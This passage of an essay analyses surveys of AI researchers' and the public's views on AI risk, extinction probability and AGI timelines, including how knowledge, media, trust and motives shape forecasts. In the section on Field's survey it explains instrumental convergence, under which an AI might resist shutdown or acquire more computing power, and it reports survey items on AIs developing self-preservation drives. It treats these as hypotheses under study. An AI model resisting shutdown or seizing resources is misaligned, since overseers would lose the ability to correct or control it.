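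Belief in AGI can go with both enthusiasm and fear. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible disaster) or the difficulty of controlling AI as their main worry, though only 5% did, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI. These figures are averages for the whole group, so the enthusiasts and the worriers may be different people.

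### Experts and the public

Experts are much less worried about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 experts, surveyed between August and October. Pew found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so it measures technical understanding by professional work on AI. Some of the conferences were about policy, social science or ethics, and not every expert builds AI systems.

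| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

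The question about concern and excitement covered the growing use of AI in daily life and did not mention superhuman AI. People worried about automated customer service and people worried about extinction could both choose "more concerned than excited". The experts also work in AI, so most of them have good reason to expect to benefit from it personally, regardless of how much they know about the technology.

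Part of the gap between the experts and the public exists because most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% would have expected a positive effect, and the gap with the public would have been 33 percentage points instead of 39.

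Despite experts' optimism about AI, six in ten of those at universities and 39% of those at private companies had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Both experts and the public worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) examined how people weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. It surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, in early 2023. Each participant saw 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how positive they felt about it overall.

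On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen within the decade, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. We would not expect this if a short timeline were the main cause of fear. Scenarios about existential threats were an exception. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the public both expected and feared these more, while the experts thought them very unlikely.

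The groups also combined risk and benefit differently. A simple way to write a person's overall judgement of a scenario is:

overall value = a + (b × benefit) − (c × risk)

The weights a person gives to benefit and risk are b and c, and a is a constant. In Petrova's account of the published study, b was about three times c among the experts, while the public weighted risk more heavily than the experts did. Suppose a new use of AI adds one point of benefit and two points of risk. Someone with the experts' weights will see it as a net gain (3 − 2 = 1), and someone who weighs the two equally will see it as a net loss (1 − 2 = −1). These two people could agree completely about what the technology does and still disagree about how much risk is worth accepting, a disagreement that technical understanding cannot settle.

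The ratings were quick reactions to brief scenarios, collected a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so they may not reflect considered views. But other research also suggests that experts and the public differ more about benefits than about risks. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with respondents to a 2023 British government survey. Less than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. When asked about harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

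Bao, Calice and Brossard found something similar in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They sorted people by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. The largest class of scientists, at 41%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, much like the ambivalent class in the Swedish survey. Only 21% of the public was ambivalent. Another 21% of scientists and 4% of the public were positive, and 10% of scientists and 25% of the public were sceptical. If the sceptical class saw high risks and low benefits, as its name suggests, then 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. The scientists were far more likely to see high benefits as well.

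Members of the public who know more about AI do not reliably worry less about it. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, and others in which people with more technical competence tended to be more trusting. Tully and colleagues found that Americans who scored higher on tests of AI literacy were less inclined to use AI. If a little knowledge makes people warier, as some of these results suggest, professionals' low concern probably has causes besides knowledge, such as a liking for technology that led them into the field.

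### Knowledge of AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is one of the few studies to measure knowledge of machine learning and of AI safety separately. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in AI, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

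| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
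| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters of belief. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", respondents who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the risks were overstated. They preferred to build AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

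These clusters are sets of correlated answers, and many people fit neither neatly. According to the paper's abstract, 78% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (its table gives 77%). Since 43% thought that such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think that the risks deserve researchers' attention even though some people exaggerate them.

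Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The safety researchers were the most worried group and the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. Among these specialists, those who thought AGI was closer therefore seem to have feared it more. Brauner and colleagues found the opposite when they compared experts with the public.

One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI designing vaccines and an AI trading shares would both fail if someone switched them off, and both could do better with more computing power. Either might therefore resist being shut down or try to acquire more computers, although nobody gave it that aim. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to doubt that people can always turn off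 an AI that misbehaves.

Few of Field's experts knew the term well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Only 2% were similarly unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

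The experts who were least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance in that belief. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

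However, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar than the rest with machine-learning terms. Someone could cite this result to argue that fear of AI comes from ignorance, or cite the results on safety terms to argue that complacency does.

### Whether familiarity causes concern

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. If so, experts who learned the arguments would become more concerned. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety or work in it, which would also produce a correlation between familiarity and concern.

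The safety researchers alone could have produced much of the −0.23 correlation that Field found. Their averages in the table are all sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from seven people. Most of the survey's safety researchers had taken part in the AI safety fellowship that funded the study. On the statement that risks are overstated, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else. If they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else, on a five-point scale, they alone would create a correlation of roughly −0.16 across the sample, about two-thirds of what Field found. The two-point gap is an assumption, but the estimate shows how much a few people who chose a career in AI safety could affect the result.

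The answers about self-preservation also count against Field's explanation. Instrumental convergence is an argument that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, so people who know it should be much more likely to expect this. But the safety researchers' average agreement that AIs will do so was only about 0.4 points higher than the academics', and half of all respondents agreed, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The groups disagreed far more about whether people could turn such an AI off. Many experts seem to have expected AIs to try to preserve themselves without knowing the name of the argument, and still thought the danger was manageable.

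Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. In one passage, Stuart Russell explained why advanced AI might be hard to align with human aims. In another, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about new technologies. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, which served as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

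The readings hardly changed anyone's mind. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages about catastrophe were not clearly more persuasive than the baseline. Some readers rejected the arguments for specific reasons. One, who was familiar with the argument from having just read it, objected to extrapolating from a trend on a graph and compared this to using Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer parts, to predict impossibly small transistors.

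The experiment is only weak evidence that learning about AI safety has no effect. Only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, and a term-long course might do more, particularly for people who have never encountered the arguments. For now, the correlation between familiarity and concern is real but small, and selection could explain most of it.

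### The biggest worry and the probability of extinction

Surveys of AI researchers have produced seemingly contradictory results about extinction. Grace and colleagues found that the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% were about existential risk, fewer than were about malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the impact on jobs (7.1%), the public misunderstanding AI (5.4%) or hype (5.1%).

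Both results could come from the same people. Suppose 100 researchers each give extinction a 5% probability and also think that AI is already spreading misinformation. If asked an open question about their biggest worry, all 100 might say misinformation, because it is happening now and they feel able to do something about it. Their answers would then make it look as if nobody worries about extinction, even though they all give it a 5% probability.

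The results also depend on how researchers sort the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The team put 4.0% of the answers under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified safety fears and 1.0% under human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up at most about 12% of the answers, since one answer could count towards up to three topics. But a fair comparison would also combine the topics about people using AI badly. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about people using AI badly were still about twice as common as worries about losing control of it.

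Probability questions have a different weakness, since people are asked for a number even if they have never thought about the subject. Someone may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey by Grace and colleagues and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for probabilities reveals little about their uncertainty or the range of their concerns. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

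She has a good case, because answers to an open question don't show how likely researchers think extinction is. If a nuclear engineer's biggest worry is the cost of new reactors, we still don't know how likely the engineer thinks a meltdown is. Policymakers can use the open answers to see which problems researchers consider most pressing, but they need the probabilities to see how many take extinction seriously.

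The same dangers were most prominent in both surveys. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers whose median estimate was 5% also rated disinformation and deepfakes as especially threatening. Of these researchers, 70% wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have a higher priority. People can therefore worry about present harms and still care about the risk of catastrophe.

### Opinion in autumn 2026

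By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted its development to slow down. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll followed several public warnings about AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported one by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term.

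The public's fear of superhuman AI, like the researchers', depends on how a pollster asks about it. Almost three-quarters were concerned when Quinnipiac named the threat. But when people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The public, like the researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' open question two years earlier, seems to fear people using AI more than AI itself.

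A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found similar concern. In it, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that its pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But people can think that AI is moving too fast without expecting superhuman AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

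*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% of the public wanted AI companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, a total of 77%.

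The two polls may have offered different choices, so the difference between their figures should not be read as the remaining gap in concern. A majority among people who study AI risk would also mean much less than a majority among a broad sample of published authors, so a news report of the result is weak evidence about the whole field. People can also favour a slowdown without fearing AI. An optimist might want one to give regulators time to catch up, and experts and the public already agreed in 2024 that lax regulation was the greater danger.

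The gap in concern between researchers and the public has probably narrowed, but no survey has measured by how much. The best evidence is that people close to the technology now voice worries that were less common among them before. For example, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The public's overall view changed little in 2026. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. If researchers have become more worried and the public has not, the two groups are closer than Pew found them in 2024. But Pew's gap was 36 percentage points, and many researchers would have to change their minds to close it.

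## Media exposure, trust and motivated reasoning

In the surveys so far, technical understanding accounts for only a small part of the differences in when people expect superhuman AI. What people read and watch, whom they trust and what they stand to gain may account for more. Any of these could also be a confounder. For example, if people who know little about AI get most of their ideas about it from films in which it takes over the world, the films might lead them to expect superhuman AI early. A sceptic might then wrongly attribute that belief to their lack of knowledge.

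### Films and news

Media coverage can make people's forecasts for superhuman AI earlier or later, depending on how it portrays AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American discourse about AI into narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Hype and doom both rest on the assumption that AI works very well and is improving fast, though they differ over whether powerful AI will be good for people. Denial and normalcy imply weaker AI or slower change. Reading only enthusiasts, or only people who fear extinction, may therefore lead someone to expect superhuman AI soon.

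News coverage can also make a warning about AI's dangers sound like a prediction that they are close. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Morris argues that some of them may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, while headlines implied that extinction might be near. Morris did not measure whether the coverage affected anyone's beliefs.

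*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) looked for such effects in a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Respondents ticked the things they thought AI could do, and 228 of them (19%) ticked "take over the world". People who got information about AI from entertainment were not clearly more or less likely to tick this than people who did not. But those who used entertainment or the news as a source were about 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely to think that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance.

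Believing that media depictions of AI are realistic might matter more than seeing them. Of the 455 respondents who thought that entertainment depicts AI realistically, 24% thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the 175 who thought the depictions were unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship (p = 0.005), but their test probably included the hundreds of people with no opinion about realism. A test on these two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the link is real, its cause is unclear, since people who already fear an AI takeover may find *The Terminator* more realistic. The results also don't show when respondents thought a takeover could happen.

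In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 volunteers said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly. But people are often wrong about what influenced them, and the researchers had advertised the survey on science fiction forums.

Media exposure can also make people feel that they understand AI when they don't. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 59.5% agreed that they understood what counts as AI, but only 47% recognised digital recommendation systems as AI, and 35% thought that wireless networks were AI. Volunteers in Santos and colleagues' survey rated their familiarity with AI at 3.78 out of 5, but their familiarity with neural networks, on which most current AI is built, at only 3.0. Someone who has watched many videos about the arrival of AGI may rate their own knowledge as good and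 give an early date for it. In a poll, this would look like evidence that knowledgeable people expect AGI soon, even if the person has learned only what other people predict.

### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the same people before and after they heard a warning about AI. At an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Both before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.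 The table leaves out one of them, who had never heard the arguments before.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their estimates. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, so people who had known less tended to give higher probabilities. An hour's exposure had produced the pattern sceptics describe, in which the less informed are more alarmed. A pollster who surveyed the audience only after the talk could have concluded that ignorance causes fear, when the newcomers had just heard arguments that the others already knew. The newcomers'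 confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate was already between 40% and 60% before Soares began. Some people may have raised their answers because they thought the organisers wanted them to. The drop among self-described experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares asked about danger rather than dates, so the talk may have left people's timelines unchanged.

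### Giving people a date

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, co-author of the 2018 American survey on HLMI, tested whether people adopt the dates that experts give them. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

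According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates people read barely changed their estimates. Those dates spanned 34 years, so the groups' estimates should have differed widely if people simply adopted the timelines they hear. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected any difference between two groups of more than a sixth of a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely.

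The results on worry are less clear. Only the people who read the 2060 forecast were significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But according to UC Merced's account, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result.

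Reading one short text is very different from seeing headlines about AGI for years, and people who have already heard many predictions may ignore another. But because this experiment used random assignment, it is better evidence of how media exposure affects the dates people expect than the surveys of film and news audiences are. It suggests that a single report of an expert forecast does little to change when people expect AI to take over human work.

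### Trust in the people who give dates

How far a forecast should move a listener depends on what the listener thinks the forecaster would have said if it were false. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(says "soon" if it is true) / P(says "soon" if it is false)

Suppose two people who know the same amount about AI each give AGI a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) of arriving by 2035, and then hear the head of an AI company predict that it will. Both think the company head would predict this 90% of the time if AGI were going to arrive by then. One trusts the company and thinks its head would predict this only 30% of the time if AGI were not going to arrive by then, so this person's odds triple to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The other thinks the company head would still predict it 80%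 of the time in that case, to attract investors, so this person's odds rise only to 0.28, a probability of 22%.

By the same reasoning, a forecast is more persuasive when it goes against the forecaster's interest. If the head of an AI company said AGI was fifty years away, few people would dismiss the forecast as marketing.

Many people distrust AI companies. Dreksler and colleagues found low to middling public trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and some of the volunteers questioned by Santos and colleagues called AI a "marketing buzzword". *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. But people can distrust a company's promises about safety and still believe its forecasts. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless may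 find it easy to believe they are close to building something dangerous.

Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll comes closest to measuring trust and expectations together. People with low scores on its knowledge test trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as university researchers for guidance on AI safety. They also thought the companies developing advanced AI should decide how to develop it, while high scorers preferred to leave that decision to international scientific organisations. About a quarter of high scorers trusted no one for guidance on safety.

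Low scorers were the least likely to expect superhuman AI, though they should have been the most likely if trust in companies made people adopt the companies' early dates. Perhaps they did not know what company heads predict. Trust may also have raised their expectations from an even lower level. To find out whether it did, the pollsters would have to compare trusting and distrustful people with the same test score, but the published results do not include this comparison.

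### When knowledge widens disagreement

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that one wants or that suits one's group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues found that knowledge did not protect people against it when they judged climate change. For a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, they tested the scientific knowledge and numeracy of about 1,500 Americans and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. Across the whole sample, people with higher scores were slightly less concerned. But higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, and with less concern among people with hierarchical and individualist values, so the two groups disagreed most among their highest scorers.

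In a later experiment, Kahan's team gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results to interpret. Some people read that it showed the effect of a skin cream on a rash, and others that the same numbers showed the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version, but on the gun ban version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan argues that a person's opinion about guns or the climate has almost no effect on policy but a large effect on how friends and neighbours see them, so it is in people's interest to use their skills to defend their group's position. Other researchers who repeated the gun experiment got mixed results. People may also check a result more carefully because it conflicts with what they already believe, even if they have no wish to fit in.

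If Kahan's finding applied to AI, it could hide a strong relation between knowledge and timelines. Suppose that half the population likes the technology industry and half dislikes it. Each extra level of knowledge moves the enthusiasts' expected date five years earlier and the critics' date five years later. The average effect of knowledge is then zero, and a survey that ignored the two groups could find no correlation, much as Fors Connolly and colleagues did for machines that do all jobs. To find the hidden pattern, researchers would have to estimate a model such as:

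expected wait = a + bK + cG + d(K × G)

K is knowledge, and G is 1 for critics and −1 for enthusiasts. One more level of knowledge changes the expected wait by b + d years for critics and b − d years for enthusiasts. In this example, b is 0 and d is 5. The published results of the Swedish and American surveys do not include an estimate of d for any pair of groups.

In the United States, opinion on whether superhuman AI will come hardly differs by political party. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 65% of Democrats, 67% of Republicans and 71% of independents expected it. The AI Policy Institute also found small party gaps on policy. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The widest party gap on any proposal was 11 percentage points, on export controls. Voters differed far more by age, with concern about AI outweighing excitement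 for 41% of those under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 or over.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also hold that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue. But in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez conclude from a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians that beliefs about who will win and lose from AI already divide voters along party lines. These results are compatible, because voters can agree on the need for an off switch and still disagree about whether AI will take workers' jobs. Members of either party currently have little partisan reason to prefer one AGI date over another, but Kahan's pattern could still emerge for timelines if one party adopted "AGI is near" as its position.

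### Who gains from which date

People can also have financial or professional reasons to prefer a particular date for AGI. AI companies and their investors gain from the belief that AGI is near, because it justifies spending enormous sums now. Morris associates the hype narrative mainly with the leaders of AI startups and the venture capitalists who fund them. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of technology workers. However, this result concerns policy preferences rather than beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and it could reflect self-selection. Companies can also gain from the belief that AGI is distant, for instance when legislators propose to regulate it.

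Organisations that warn of an AI catastrophe also gain from predicting it will come soon, because they can expect more attention and donations if disaster might strike within five years than if it is fifty years away. Soares was also promoting a book when he gave his warning, though he may have believed it before he had anything to gain from it.

Academics and people whose jobs AI threatens may prefer to believe that superhuman AI is far off. A professor who has spent decades on other methods has reason to hope that language models will not lead to AGI, and doctors and lawyers have reason to hope that their skills will stay scarce. Nader and colleagues cite research from before ChatGPT in which doctors thought that the media exaggerated AI's achievements and librarians had very little fear that AI would replace them. These views could be wishful thinking, but doctors and librarians also know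 parts of their work that outsiders overlook.

Almost everyone in the debate has some motive for the date they give, so pointing out an opponent's motive does little to show who is right. It also doesn't show that the motive affected the forecast. To show that, researchers would have to find that people with more at stake give more convenient dates than similar people with less at stake. For example, they could compare lab employees who own many company shares with colleagues in the same jobs who own few.

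### Predictions since 1950

Researchers have tested one personal motive, the wish to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this against 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

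The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of these predictions. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, about nine would have fallen that close by chance. The data therefore give little support to the supposed law.

But this is a narrow test of wishful thinking. A 30-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing might be just as happy with a date twenty years away, and the test would miss that kind of wishful thinking. If wanting to benefit from AI affected people's forecasts, older people should expect developments sooner, especially those they would welcome. Older Swedes did expect AI's effects somewhat sooner, but the link with age was much weaker for medical advances than for uncontrollable superintelligence, which hardly anyone wants.

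Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the suspicion that AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away. Roughly a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range suits predictors because it is close enough to make work on AI seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong for most of their career. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts also reports weak evidence of a cluster around 20 years, but little sign that bias caused it.

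The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently instead used a column about how each person reached their prediction, in which one option was "expert authority". As a result, Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared both as an expert and as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Almost nine years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the original conclusion.

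AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts an edited version of the same data by the predictors' occupations. The table combines the median dates from that analysis with percentages Armstrong calculated for the same groups after learning of the error.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
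| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People outside these fields gave by far the latest dates, which is the opposite of what the sceptics' claim implies. However, the data are sparse, and this group includes only people who chose to publish a prediction about AI, who may have little in common with the general public. Futurists gave dates about as early as AGI researchers did, although futurists need no training in how AI works. Commitment to the idea of AGI therefore seems to have mattered more than technical understanding.

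AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* points out that people who volunteer public predictions give earlier dates than people surveyed more randomly. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guessed that this makes the median date less than a decade earlier, and that drawing predictions from groups selected for optimism makes it about two decades earlier. Both figures are rough judgements from 2015.

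### Which explanations have the most support

Self-selection is the best-supported explanation, because people who have chosen to work on AGI or its dangers give early dates in several independent datasets. Age is the second best supported, because adjusting for it further weakens the link in the Swedish data between self-rated knowledge and later dates.

Media exposure is a more plausible confounder than trust. It can change how dangerous people think AI is, at least briefly, but the only randomised experiment on when people expect superhuman AI found almost no effect. Trust varies with knowledge, as a confounder must, but in Bryson Gillette's poll the less knowledgeable people who trusted companies more were also less likely to expect superhuman AI, so trust does not explain that difference.

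Financial motives could plausibly influence beliefs on every side of the debate, but nobody has separated their effect from self-selection. Party identity and the wish to live to see AI have the least support as explanations, because surveys that could have revealed their influence found little sign of it.

### A survey that could separate them

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to use validated measures of each one and survey the same people several times over a few years. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies and the limited use of validated measures among the main gaps in research on public opinion about AI.

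| Factor | How to measure it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | Separate tests of how AI systems work and what the newest ones can do, plus a self-rating | Dates change after test scores change, among people with the same media diet, trust and stake |
| Media | A one-week diary of everything the person reads or watches about AI, sorted by Morris's four narratives | Dates change after the diet changes, even if test scores stay the same |
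| Trust | Separate ratings of company heads, academics and safety advocates, and the date the person thinks each group gives | Dates move towards those of the group the person trusts most |
| Stake | Shares, salary, donations, party and the risk to the person's own job | People with more at stake give more convenient dates, especially if they score highly on the tests |

The survey should ask respondents what they think each group predicts, because people can't adopt a timeline they haven't heard. For their own timelines, respondents would read one precise definition of superhuman AI and give the probability that it will exist by each of several fixed years. This format keeps people who think it will never exist in the analysis.

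The sample would need extra researchers and frontier lab staff. A survey needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and testing for Kahan's pattern would take at least that many people in each group. That is a lot of lab employees, but recruiting them may be possible, since more than a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Repeated polls of different people can show that opinion has changed, but not why. For example, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which covers the AIMS surveys of 2021 to 2023, reports that Americans came to expect sentient AI increasingly soon. If researchers question the same people each time, they can relate changes in each person's forecast to changes in that person's knowledge, media diet, trust and stake:

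change in forecast = n + k(change in knowledge) + m(change in media) + r(change in trust) + s(change in stake) + error

The forecast is the probability of superhuman AI by a fixed year, and n is the effect of news that reaches everyone between two rounds. Subtracting each person's earlier answer from their later one removes the effect of fixed traits. But people's stakes seldom change, so the estimate of s would depend on the few who changed jobs or sold their shares between rounds.

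This method would not fully separate cause from effect. A person who comes to expect AGI soon may then read more about it, and the diary would make the reading look like the cause. Experiments within the survey could help. Besides giving randomly chosen participants lessons on AI, the researchers could have everyone read the same forecast, attributed at random to a company head, a professor or a safety advocate, to measure how much people discount a date because of who gives it. Menon and Zhang did not test whether the experts' credibility mattered.

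Taking part would teach people about AI, since anyone who takes the same test every six months is likely to look up some answers. The researchers would therefore need to question a new sample in each round and compare its answers with those of the regular participants.

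## Which groups' forecasts came closer to events

Sceptics who dismiss short timelines as ignorance assume, usually without saying so, that people who know more about AI forecast it better. If they didn't, a forecaster's ignorance would be no reason to doubt an early date. Enough forecasts can now be compared with events to test this assumption.

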